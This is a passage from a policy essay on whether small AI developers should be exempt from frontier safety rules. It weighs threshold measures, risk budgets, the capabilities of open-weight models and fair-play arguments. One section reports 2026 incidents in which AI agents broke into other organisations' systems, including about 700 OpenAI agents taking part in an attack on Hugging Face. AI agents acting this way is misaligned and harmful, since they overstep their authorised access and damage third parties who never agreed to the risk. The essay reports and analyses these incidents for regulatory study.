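
- Firms differ in productivity and all sell at the same price, p. The regulator can observe how much a firm produces but not how productive it is.
- Every unit of output harms outsiders. The harm is h_N per unit if the firm is unregulated and a smaller amount, h_R, if it is regulated. Regulation reduces the harm without eliminating it.
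- A regulated firm pays a fixed compliance cost plus an extra cost for each unit it produces.
- Only firms that produce more than a set quantity, q_E, are regulated.

Firms then sort themselves into three groups. The most productive firms produce more than q_E and comply. The least productive would have produced less than q_E anyway, so the threshold doesn't affect them. Firms in between would like to produce more than q_E but produce exactly that amount to stay exempt, which economists call bunching. If the regulation applied to everyone, some bunched firms would be larger, while others would be smaller or would close.

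Bunching firms produce less than they profitably could, but bunching can also reduce harm. Suppose a firm could earn $10 million by complying and producing 100 units, or $10.5 million by staying exempt and producing 60, so it stays exempt. If each regulated unit does $10,000 of harm, complying would have led to $1 million of harm. If each unregulated unit does $15,000 of harm, the exempt firm does $900,000 in total, and the public is safer than if the firm had complied. If each does $20,000, the total is $1.2 million, and the public is worse off.

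Kaplow uses this comparison to work out whether a regulator should raise the line. In simplified form, the effect of raising it slightly is:

change in welfare = J × (h_R × q_R − h_N × q_E) + the sum, over bunched firms, of (p − marginal cost − h_N)

J is the number of firms that cut their output to the line as it rises, and q_R is each firm's output before the cut. The first part is the change in harm from those firms. The second part covers the firms already at the line, which now produce a little more. Each extra unit is worth its price minus the cost of making it and the harm it does.

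The formula doesn't include the cost of compliance. A firm on the verge of cutting its output to the exemption threshold earns the same profit whether or not it does, so what it would save on compliance equals what it would lose on sales. For society those two amounts cancel out, leaving only the difference in harm. Compliance costs still affect which firms are close to making that cut, but Kaplow finds that higher costs don't necessarily justify a higher threshold. If unregulated output does enough harm, it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. A higher threshold is easier to justify when the regulation removes little of the harm, because less is lost when firms escape it.

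Earlier work was more favourable to exemptions. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) found a case for lighter requirements on smaller firms when compliance is relatively cheaper for large ones. But Kaplow points out that they assumed the government could observe each firm's type and that regulations worked as taxes on output. Neither assumption fits the AI laws compared earlier, which impose duties according to a few published numbers.

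Kaplow's model doesn't fit AI exactly either, since the danger from an AI model doesn't rise steadily with each unit its developer sells. But it shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a developer cuts a planned training run from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 9 × 10^25 to stay below a compute threshold. Its model will probably be less capable, which may make up for the missing safeguards. A developer avoiding a revenue threshold can train the same model and sell less of it, or give it away. The exemption then removes the safeguards without making the model any less dangerous.

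The model also leaves out competition policy and firms' difficulty in raising money, two of the main reasons people give for helping startups. If large AI companies would otherwise face no serious rivals, an exemption could be worth some added risk, but Appenzeller and Perault would have to show how much competition it would add.

### Pierce and Bradford on small firms' harm

Richard Pierce, another law professor, rejected special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). According to Bradford, Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even if no law exempted them. Pierce concluded that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs and should not exist otherwise.

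Liability law gives some support to Pierce. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care, but it can't pay more than it owns. If the protein company has $10 million in assets and causes $1 billion in damage, its victims recover at most 1% of their losses unless it is insured. Kaplow notes that economists often justify regulation on these grounds, even though lawmakers often exempt the firms least able to pay. He cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries subject to liability.

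Bradford replied that a good rule can be improved by exempting some of the firms it covers. To show this, he assumes that compliance has a fixed cost, F, plus a variable cost, a, for each unit of size, and that regulation prevents an amount of harm, b, for each unit of size. Exempting a firm is then efficient if:

size < F ÷ (b − a)

Suppose we measure a developer's size by its revenue, and that compliance costs $1.5 million plus one cent per dollar of revenue, while the duties prevent four cents of harm per dollar of revenue. Costs and benefits are equal, at $2 million each, when revenue is $50 million. Firms with less revenue than that should be exempt, because compliance would cost more than the harm it prevents.

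If Pierce is right that small firms do more harm for their size, the duties prevent more than four cents of harm per dollar at small firms, and the line should be lower. But Bradford argues that there should still be a line. As a firm's size approaches zero, so does the harm it can do, while the fixed cost of regulating it stays the same, so at some point the cost must exceed the harm. He reaches the same conclusion from the opposite assumption, held by critics of big business such as Ralph Nader, that large firms do more harm for their size.

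That reply works for minimum wages and factory smoke. An employer with no employees underpays nobody, and a closed factory emits nothing. It is much weaker for AI if size means revenue or staff, because a laboratory with no customers can still have a model that someone steals and misuses. Some of the harm is then present at any size. If regulation prevents an amount H even at a developer with no revenue, the formula becomes:

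size < (F − H) ÷ (b − a)

If H is $900,000 a year, the revenue line in the example drops from $50 million to $20 million. Once H reaches the fixed cost of $1.5 million, no developer should be exempt for having low revenue. This would apply to the protein company, because the duties prevent $2.5 million of harm there whatever it earns.

Pierce's case is therefore stronger for dangerous AI models than for most of the businesses he and Bradford had in mind. Bradford's argument still justifies exempting developers whose models could do little harm. He says that the relevant measure of size differs between regulations and should reflect the regulated conduct. For catastrophic risk, that conduct is building and handling a dangerous model, and none of the usual measures of size captures that directly.

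### Choosing a measure

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on how to regulate frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which contains their advice, divides possible thresholds into those based on the developer (such as headcount), the cost of the model (including its compute), the model's abilities or risks, and its impact once people use it. The report takes no position on any bill, but it recommends choosing a threshold to suit the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue may be appropriate if lawmakers want to encourage startups, but if they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability.

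Bommasani and colleagues then say lawmakers should ask when the developer will know the figure, whether there is an agreed way to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. They add that letting regulated companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them can lead to widespread "null compliance", and give earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

Each measure makes errors in both directions:

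| Measure | Whom it wrongly exempts | Whom it wrongly burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The maker of a specialised but dangerous model, or of a strong model distilled from another | A startup with one large model that has few dangerous abilities |
| Training cost | A developer that cheaply adapts someone else's powerful model | A startup that raised its money for a single expensive run |
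| Total revenue | A rich laboratory that sells nothing | A large company from another industry that is trying out AI |
| AI research spending | A frugal developer with a dangerous model | A company spending heavily on low-risk AI |
| Measured capability | A developer whose tests missed a dangerous ability | A tiny laboratory that can't afford the duties its test results bring |

**Training compute** does well on these tests, for the reasons given in the first section. But Bommasani and colleagues say that it should not be used alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Its errors also grow over time. Cheaper chips bring developers with less money above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below it. Regulators couldn't fix both errors by moving the threshold, because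 raising it would exempt even more of those models and lowering it would burden more startups.

Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could update a compute threshold fast enough. They compare it to a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were larger than that. Parameter count is a different measure from compute, but the example shows how quickly a technical limit can go out of date.

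**Training cost** is easier to relate to a company's budget than compute is, but it is harder to define. Appenzeller and Perault ask whether a developer that pays $10 million to fine-tune a model another company trained for $40 million has spent $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that the final training run for one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's small models cost under $1,000, but that all the research behind it, including Meta's work on the model it was built from, may have cost close to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would exempt that model if only the final run counted, but cover it if all the research did.

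They also estimate that as much as 90% of a model's total cost comes from experiments, data preparation and failed attempts before the final run. If so, a startup with a $15 million final run could have spent $150 million in all. The wording of the law would determine whether a $100 million threshold covered the startup.

Appenzeller and Perault prefer to measure smallness by **revenue**. Accountants already calculate it, and it doesn't depend on how developers divided up the training. It also comes late in a startup's life, when the company has a product that sells and can pay lawyers and auditors. Revenue is therefore a good measure of ability to pay, but it is a poor measure of danger, as the earlier case of the laboratory with no revenue showed. Appenzeller and Perault would accept that weakness, since they want the law to regulate how people use AI and not how companies develop it. Their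 approach leaves little protection against theft of an unreleased model or an accident during internal use.

Where the threshold is set matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault mention two possible models, a congressional bill on competition between online platforms with a $550 billion cutoff and a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold. They reject a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low. The Texas threshold is 200 times California's $500 million and would exempt even the $20 billion incumbent. An exemption that broad would cover far more than startups, which undercuts their argument for it.

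Other measures of company size have similar problems. Bommasani and colleagues caution that DeepSeek, a small company, built a very influential model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount too. A generic size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only exploring AI. A compute threshold can exclude such companies, and California's mostly does.

Exemptions could also depend on a company's age. *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls it unfair to exempt firms for being small. It proposes favouring firms less than two years old instead, perhaps by exempting them from most regulations. Age is easy to check, and the relief ends automatically. But a new AI company can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model within two years, while a small, struggling firm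 in its third year would get no help.

A threshold based on **AI research spending** covers well-funded laboratories that have little revenue. It also counts experiments and failed runs, which a training-cost test can leave out, and developers know their budgets in advance. But AI research spending is hard to define. A company near the threshold can stay under it by classifying engineers' salaries as product support. The threshold may also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on driving software, even though that software could never help anyone make a weapon.

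Spending tests are part of a wider case for regulating companies instead of models. Several safety duties already apply naturally to a whole company, which needs one security programme to protect all its models and one system for reporting incidents. If a company's status depends on its total AI activity, it can't escape its duties by producing its next dangerous model with a cheap training run or by keeping the model for internal use. The California Report's warning about company-level measures concerns customary ones that ignore the specifics of AI, so it doesn't rule out measures like those in Anthropic's framework, which counts only AI revenue and AI research spending. But the approach fails for developers such as the protein company, which is dangerous because of one model and would count as small under any plausible spending test.

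**Measured capability** is the measure closest to the danger. Regulators could, for example, test how well models find software vulnerabilities and impose duties only on developers whose models do well. Outsiders can repeat such tests. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach promising but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough. The results also arrive only after training. Testing brings back the problem of fixed costs, because if every developer has to run expensive tests to find out whether it is exempt, the exemption saves it much less.

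A cheap filter can limit that cost, and Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, think compute may work best as such a filter. In the earlier example, a closer look was worthwhile if it cost less than $350,000 per company. But the filter would have to use more than compute, because the protein company's 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below every main threshold in current law. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for models trained on biological data would have covered it.

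Measures of wealth can still help decide who pays. If the protein company can't afford its duties, the government could cover the $1.5 million. The duties prevent $2.5 million in harm and cost $1.8 million whoever pays, so society would still be $700,000 better off than under an exemption, before counting the cost of raising the money. An exemption would save the company the same $1.5 million but leave the people at risk to bear the harm.

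## How much exempted risk can a safety regime bear?

A regulator that applies the cost and harm rule to one developer at a time could grant many exemptions that are each sensible but together leave the public in more danger than the regulator intended. To avoid that, it needs a risk budget, which is the most risk from exempt developers that a regime can leave uncovered and still meet its aim.

Other industries put numbers on such aims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit applies to each hour flown, so a billion flight-hours at the limit would still bring one such failure on average. A risk budget limits the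 total risk, so the more exempt developers there are, the less risk each can carry.

AI laws rarely state an aim this precisely. The FRONTIER Act does not require catastrophic risk to be brought below any particular level, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*) points out. Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set a figure, but advise against basing decisions on it alone, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable and a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler's group would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities call for which precautions. A risk budget could similarly help regulators decide where to draw an exemption line, even if nobody can measure a startup's risk to a hundredth of a percent.

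For small probabilities, the budget is roughly a subtraction:

risk budget ≈ acceptable total risk − risk that remains at covered developers

How many exemptions fit into that remainder depends on how the harms combine.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one failure

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good, such as flood defence, was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set this "summation" rule beside others, including a "weakest-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution determines the total:

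- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Here each x is one person's contribution and X is the protection everybody gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with a city wall. A lazy builder weakens the wall a little if its strength depends on the builders' combined effort, but if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the lazy builder's stretch.

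Some harms from AI add up with each person affected. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to detect benefits fraud. It needed little computing power, but it wrongly flagged minority and low-income families, who suffered unjust debt collection and family separations. If many developers sold such tools and each did a similar amount of harm, exempting a tenth of them would leave about a tenth of the harm uncovered, and stricter rules for the rest could make up for it. But the Dutch case shows that one low-compute system can do a great deal of harm, so a regulator would have to check that the exempt tenth was typical.

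Misuse of a dangerous model is closer to the weakest-link case, because the attacker chooses which model to use. If nine developers stop their models from helping to build a weapon and a tenth, with an equally capable model, doesn't, the attacker will use the tenth, however strong the safeguards at the other nine. In the strict version of this case, all the added risk comes from the first exemption, and exempting thirty more developers with equally capable models would hardly make the attacker's task easier.

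Varian models systems in which everyone chooses their own level of care. In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on whoever has the least to gain from care relative to its cost. Such systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. This is a problem for the argument from fixed costs, because where one failure is enough to cause harm, the developers who find compliance most expensive determine the level of safety for everyone.

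Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest-link goods. He found that people underprovide them less than summation goods, and used this to explain why disasters bring out unselfish behaviour. A person responsible for one link can't leave the work to others. But people also need to know how much effort is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants contributed to a shared good without knowing the total required. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where others could not compensate for one low contributor, and had no effect on contributions under summation. Non-binding pledges helped, especially in the weakest-link groups. AI developers face the same kind of uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly how much security will stop a determined thief from taking a model's weights.

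Many dangers fall in between. In a later note, Hirshleifer describes intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the most weight. Under this weighting, several careless developers are worse than one, but the most careless developer still has the largest effect on overall safety.

### Forty exempt developers and five covered ones

Accidents and thefts can happen at any developer, so the number of developers matters as well as the weakest one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about frontier AI: with more actors, the odds that one of them makes a catastrophic error go up. If each of n developers has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

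P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a law exempts forty small developers, each with a 0.05% (1 in 2,000) chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and covers five large ones, each with a 0.5% chance before regulation. These figures are invented. "Catastrophe" here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, as in FRONTIER's suspension power.

The forty exempt developers together have a 1.98% yearly chance of at least one catastrophe. The five large developers have a 2.48% chance, which falls to 1.24% if regulation halves the risk at each of them. The exempt group then accounts for about 61% of the remaining risk, although each exempt developer is a fifth as dangerous as a regulated one. Across all forty-five developers, regulation cuts the yearly chance from 4.41% to 3.20%. Even if it eliminated the risk at the five large developers, the yearly chance would still be 1.98%.

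That conclusion depends on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Exempt group | Covered group, after regulation | Who carries more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98% | 1.24% | Exempt |
| Only 20 exempt developers | 1.00% | 1.24% | Covered |
| Each exempt developer at 0.02% | 0.80% | 1.24% | Covered |
| Each covered developer at 1% before regulation | 1.98% | 2.48% | Covered |
| Regulation cuts risk by 10%, not 50% | 1.98% | 2.23% | Covered |
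| Regulation cuts risk by 90% | 1.98% | 0.25% | Exempt |

With forty exempt developers, five covered ones and regulation that halves risk, the result reverses if an unregulated large developer is more than sixteen times as dangerous as a small one, rather than ten times as in the example. The last row shows that a large exempt share of risk can also be a sign of success, since the share grows as regulation of the large developers improves.

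Whether to regulate the exempt group also depends on how much regulating each developer would reduce the risk, not just on the group's share of it. Halving the risk at all forty small developers would lower their group's chance by 0.99 percentage points, while halving it at the five large ones would lower theirs by 1.23. A regulator with time for five more developers would therefore achieve far more by choosing large ones. It would have to regulate about ten small developers to achieve as much as it would with one large one, and would pay the fixed costs ten times.

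The risk budget raises a separate question of whether the total risk is acceptable. If the regime aims for a yearly chance of a serious incident of at most 2%, the regulated developers use up 1.24 percentage points, which leaves room for only fifteen exempt developers at an average of 0.05% each. The other twenty-five would need some duties, or safer models, even if each passed the cost and harm rule. This count also depends on the 0.05% average being right. The protein company from the earlier example, with a 1 in 200 chance of a serious incident, would use as much of the budget as ten ordinary exempt developers.

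All these results assume that the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. Real developers share code, cloud providers and base models. Two limits hold however the risks are related:

largest single risk ≤ P ≤ sum of all the risks

For the exempt group, P must therefore lie between 0.05% and 2%. It would be 0.05% if all forty developers had built on one flawed model and could only fail together. Catastrophes would then be much rarer, but forty would happen at once, so the average number per year would stay the same. If twenty of the forty shared such a flaw, P would be about 1.04%.

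A more worrying kind of dependence is that when large developers improve their safeguards, some attackers will switch to exempt developers' models. If this raised the risk at each exempt developer from 0.05% to a little over 0.08%, it would cancel the whole benefit of regulating the large developers.

### What models below the line can do

Nobody has measured the yearly risk at a real exempt developer, but researchers have measured the capabilities of some models below the thresholds. The best evidence is on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

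Epoch AI compared open and closed models from January to late May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Open models trailed by four months on average, or six if they had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. Epoch AI warns that these figures may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

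Its data also include estimates of training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under both the European and American thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 86 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about 6.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap. Still, a model that no compute threshold in current law would cover performed about as well as the frontier models of summer 2025. The original GPT-4 of 2023 scored only 126.0, although its 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts it above the European threshold.

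Some open models come from large companies such as Alibaba. The comparison shows what developers can build with modest compute, which may be more than a typical startup can.

Dangerous skills matter more to a risk budget than general scores. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. A long attempt at that simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, didn't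 get as far but cost $1.19.

The gap was wider at the top. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best closed models reached 28.5. In 41 browser tasks, it never achieved the most serious type of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open models' lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with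 the newer GLM-5.3 leading the open models.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain both how quickly developers catch up and where they fall short. The Decoder suggests it may be why Kimi K3 does much worse on the hardest exploits than expected from its general ability. If so, a distilled model would be less dangerous than its headline scores imply, at least for attacks that need the rarest skills.

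A budget based on general capability would entirely miss specialised models, such as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, which may do poorly on general tests but very well at one dangerous task. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders want such models because they need to find the same flaws as attackers.

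### What the incidents of 2026 show

So far, the publicly reported cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems have come from the largest laboratories. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists incidents acknowledged by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In the worst incident, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. The other three companies attributed their cases to test environments left connected to the internet by mistake.

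This record supports prioritizing large developers, as current laws do. They have the most capable models and run them in enormous numbers, and they made basic mistakes despite their size. The Hugging Face case suggests that 0.5% a year may not be far-fetched for a large developer, though that attack fell well short of a catastrophe as defined here.

The incident record is much weaker evidence about small developers, because someone has to look for an incident before it can be recorded. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning 141,000 transcripts and still missed a fourth. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A startup with no duty to monitor its agents may not keep the transcripts, let alone search them. After the Hugging Face attack, Matt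 Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, claimed that similar breaches were possible with technology available well beyond the frontier laboratories. He told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral as *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, that his company's own agents had already achieved such results without the latest models, but he gave no details that an outsider could check.

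Even with a complete record, a regulator could not soon tell how large the risk is. Suppose it watched forty small developers closely for a year and saw no catastrophe. There would be about a one-in-twenty chance of that even if each developer had a 7% yearly risk of causing one, 140 times the figure in the example. To rule out a yearly risk above 0.05% with similar confidence, the regulator would need about 6,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 150 years of watching forty developers. Regulators will therefore have to rely mostly on evidence about what the models can do.

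### Why releasing weights uses up the budget differently

The budget so far has been a yearly amount, which suits an exemption from writing a transparency report. If the exemption turns out to be a mistake, the regulator ends it, the developer writes the report, and the extra risk mostly stops.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back. Closed models run on computers that their developers control, so a developer can monitor and ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic found and banned people who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because it could see how they used the model. With an open model, people run their own copies and can remove the safeguards. AISI concludes that publishing the weights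 of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A government order can't recall the copies either, so FRONTIER's power to suspend a model would be of little use once thousands of people had downloaded it.

The effect on the budget can be large. Suppose the forty small developers each publish one model during a single exempt year, and each model carries a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe every year from then on. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, compared with 1.98% if the risk had ended with the exemption. In practice, the yearly risk would change. It could fall as defenders repair the weaknesses that a model exploits, or rise as people find better ways to use it.

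Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, makes the case against worrying too much in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He had argued that GLM-5.3 was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic in April treated as too dangerous for general release, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and defenders use open models too. Hugging Face did so while investigating the OpenAI attack, when the safeguards on closed models blocked its work. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects a turbulent and expensive period for the software industry.

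His evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few weeks, and a published model remains available for years. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. It also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, so more people can run a given capability privately as the compute it needs falls.

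How much risk a release adds also depends on what is already public. If attackers can download GLM-5.3, publishing a weaker model with no special abilities gives them almost nothing new. A release that advances the best open model, or adds a specialised skill, adds far more risk. A regulator can therefore excuse many open releases from heavy duties, but it has to tell the two kinds apart before publication, while it can still prevent the release, and it can't do that if the developer is exempt from testing before release.

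### When the budget is zero

The budget for exempted risk is zero when the risk from covered developers alone reaches or exceeds the target. In the example, the five covered developers together carry a yearly risk of 1.24%, so a regime with a 1% target would miss it even if there were no exempt developers. The covered developers would first have to become safer.

A regime also cannot exempt any developer that could exceed the risk limit alone. If society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from AI, a single developer that poses a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance exceeds that limit, however careful the others are. The weakest-link rule is strictest here, and it applies to duties that keep a dangerous capability out of reach, such as securing the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, or testing such a model before release.

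Uncertainty can have the same effect. An untested developer's risk might be 0.05% or 1%, and the first may be acceptable under an aim that rules out the second. A regulator can withdraw an exemption from a paperwork duty if the higher figure looks right, but it can't undo a model's release, so the high estimate should count for more when the exemption covers release. Koessler and her co-authors treat the handling of such uncertainty as a value judgement that also involves weighing harms against benefits and the cost of precautions. thezvi argues that a law can't let anyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. That is right for models able to cause a catastrophe, but a law could still let anyone publish models that can't.

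A zero budget therefore applies to particular duties and capabilities. The translation company can stay exempt from a biosecurity test that its model could never fail, because exempting it adds no risk. A small developer whose model has the dangerous capability can't take a turn being exempt from protecting that model. If the developer can't afford the protection, it needs outside help or has to build something less dangerous.

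## When is an exemption unfair, and to whom?

A risk budget limits how many developers a regulator can excuse, but it doesn't determine which ones. An exemption can fit within the budget and still be unfair to competitors who pay for safeguards, a startup that narrowly fails to qualify, or the people exposed to the risk.

Philosophers usually explain this kind of unfairness with the principle of fair play. Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the first concise version, in 1955. Hart wrote that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to the same obedience from those who benefited. This duty does not depend on a promise. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, explains that such duties are justified because they restore equal freedom.

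In 1964, John Rawls added that the scheme must be just, benefit everyone involved, and need nearly everyone's cooperation, and that people must be able to enjoy its benefits without doing their part. Anyone who has accepted the benefits then has a duty to do their share.

Simmons doubts that a scheme must need nearly everyone's cooperation for opting out to be unfair. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect its water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the members watered. A member who waters anyway may harm nobody, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who follow the rule. A startup is often in the same position, since excusing it would hardly change the total risk.

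### What a free rider does wrong

It isn't obvious why free riding is unfair when it harms nobody. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, starts with a passenger who travels without a ticket on a transport system that trusts people to pay. He argues that she gives herself "objectionably preferential treatment" because she depends on other people's willingness to pay but isn't willing to pay herself.

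He then works out when this charge holds. A person who receives benefits from a scheme acts unfairly by not meeting the requirements it makes of her, provided that:

- the practice of taking part leaves her better off overall, counting the cost of her own compliance;
- practically everyone would not be worse off if people treated the requirement as binding, together with all the others that fairness would then make binding;
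- she isn't raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The condition about being better off protects people for whom a benefit costs too much. Cullity imagines a town that cleans its pavements to a luxurious standard and bills every resident. The price is reasonable for the work, but a poor resident would be better off with neither the cleaning nor the bill, so he isn't favouring himself if he refuses to pay.

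The same reasoning can excuse a startup. Suppose safety rules maintain public confidence in AI, which brings the translation company from the earlier example an extra $500,000 a year in profit. Compliance would cost it $1.5 million, so it would lose $1 million a year by taking part. The reasoning would not excuse an incumbent that gained $200 million from the same confidence and paid $3 million to comply.

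### Does the charge apply to exempt developers?

Applied to AI, the fair-play argument against exemptions has four premises:

1. Safety is a shared good, which developers produce by following safety rules.
2. Exempt developers benefit from the trust that others' compliance creates.
3. Exempt developers don't contribute to that trust.
4. Taking such a benefit without contributing needs a justification.

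It follows that every exemption needs a justification.

Safety is a shared good in one sense, because safeguards that prevent an engineered pandemic protect everyone, including the staff and customers of exempt companies. But much of what a large developer does to comply only stops its own models from doing harm. In *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, Finley (2021) argues that fair play binds corporations as well as people, but makes an exception for schemes that merely redress a harm. If one city pollutes its own air and its neighbour's, the neighbour's residents don't have to help pay for the clean-up, even though they benefit.

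The translation company is like the neighbouring city. Its model could hardly cause a disaster, so it owes the large laboratories little for securing the dangerous models they chose to build. This reasoning doesn't apply to the protein company, because its own model is one of the dangers that safety rules should control.

The premise about trust is plausible but harder to establish. A hospital that can't judge a startup's software may buy it because AI products in general have a decent record, and a disaster at any developer could hurt sales for every developer. But the hospital may also rely on the startup's own tests or on being able to sue the startup. Large developers can damage trust too, as they did in 2026 when their agents broke into other people's systems. A startup that sells to hospitals probably gains something from others' compliance, while one that sells a game may gain almost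 nothing.

Many exempt developers still have baseline duties, and some test their models voluntarily, so they do contribute something. A charge of unfairness has to be about a particular duty that others perform and they don't.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejected the whole principle. His main objection, as Cullity presents it, is that people can't put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for. Cullity gives a similar example, in which a homeowner leaves his shoes outside and elves repair them overnight and send him a bill. He owes them nothing, even though the work is good and the price is fair.

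Cullity agrees about the elves, but he contrasts their case with that of a fisherman who keeps polluting a lake after all the others have agreed to stop and to help clean it. The fisherman says he never asked for a cleaner lake. Cullity distinguishes the cases by asking what would happen if everyone treated similar demands as binding. Having to pay for every unrequested service worth its price would make trade so inefficient that practically everyone would be poorer. But the people who fish the lake would all be better off if everyone made a fair sacrifice to save it. Safety duties for dangerous models are more like the fisherman's duty to help save the lake than a duty to pay the elves.

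A follower of Nozick could reply that the passenger deliberately took her benefit, while the fisherman only received his. Cullity doesn't think this explains the unfairness, because passengers who pay also take the benefit. The one who doesn't pay may have boarded intending to buy a ticket, then changed her mind when no conductor appeared. Her conduct is unfair because she refuses to pay for something she has only because others pay, and the fisherman does the same.

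Most commercial developers would owe something even if Cullity were wrong about this. Simmons, who thinks only accepted benefits create debts, says a person accepts a benefit if she wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least didn't try to avoid it. A startup that enters the market and advertises its AI as trustworthy meets all of these conditions. A university laboratory that never releases its model may receive the benefit without accepting it.

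Nozick's theory also leaves room for safety duties. He would let people prohibit risky activities if they compensated anyone the ban disadvantaged. A manufacturer that had to give up its most profitable work but had other profitable options would get no compensation. On this view, the public might owe compensation to a developer that couldn't do any other work, but not to one that could make money from a safer model.

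Even if all four premises hold, a developer with a legal exemption is not a free rider in Cullity's sense. He condemns people who fail to do what a scheme requires of them, and the law doesn't require an exempt developer to perform the excused duty. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. For him, playing fair means treating yourself as subject to the same rules as everyone else, and those rules include the exemption.

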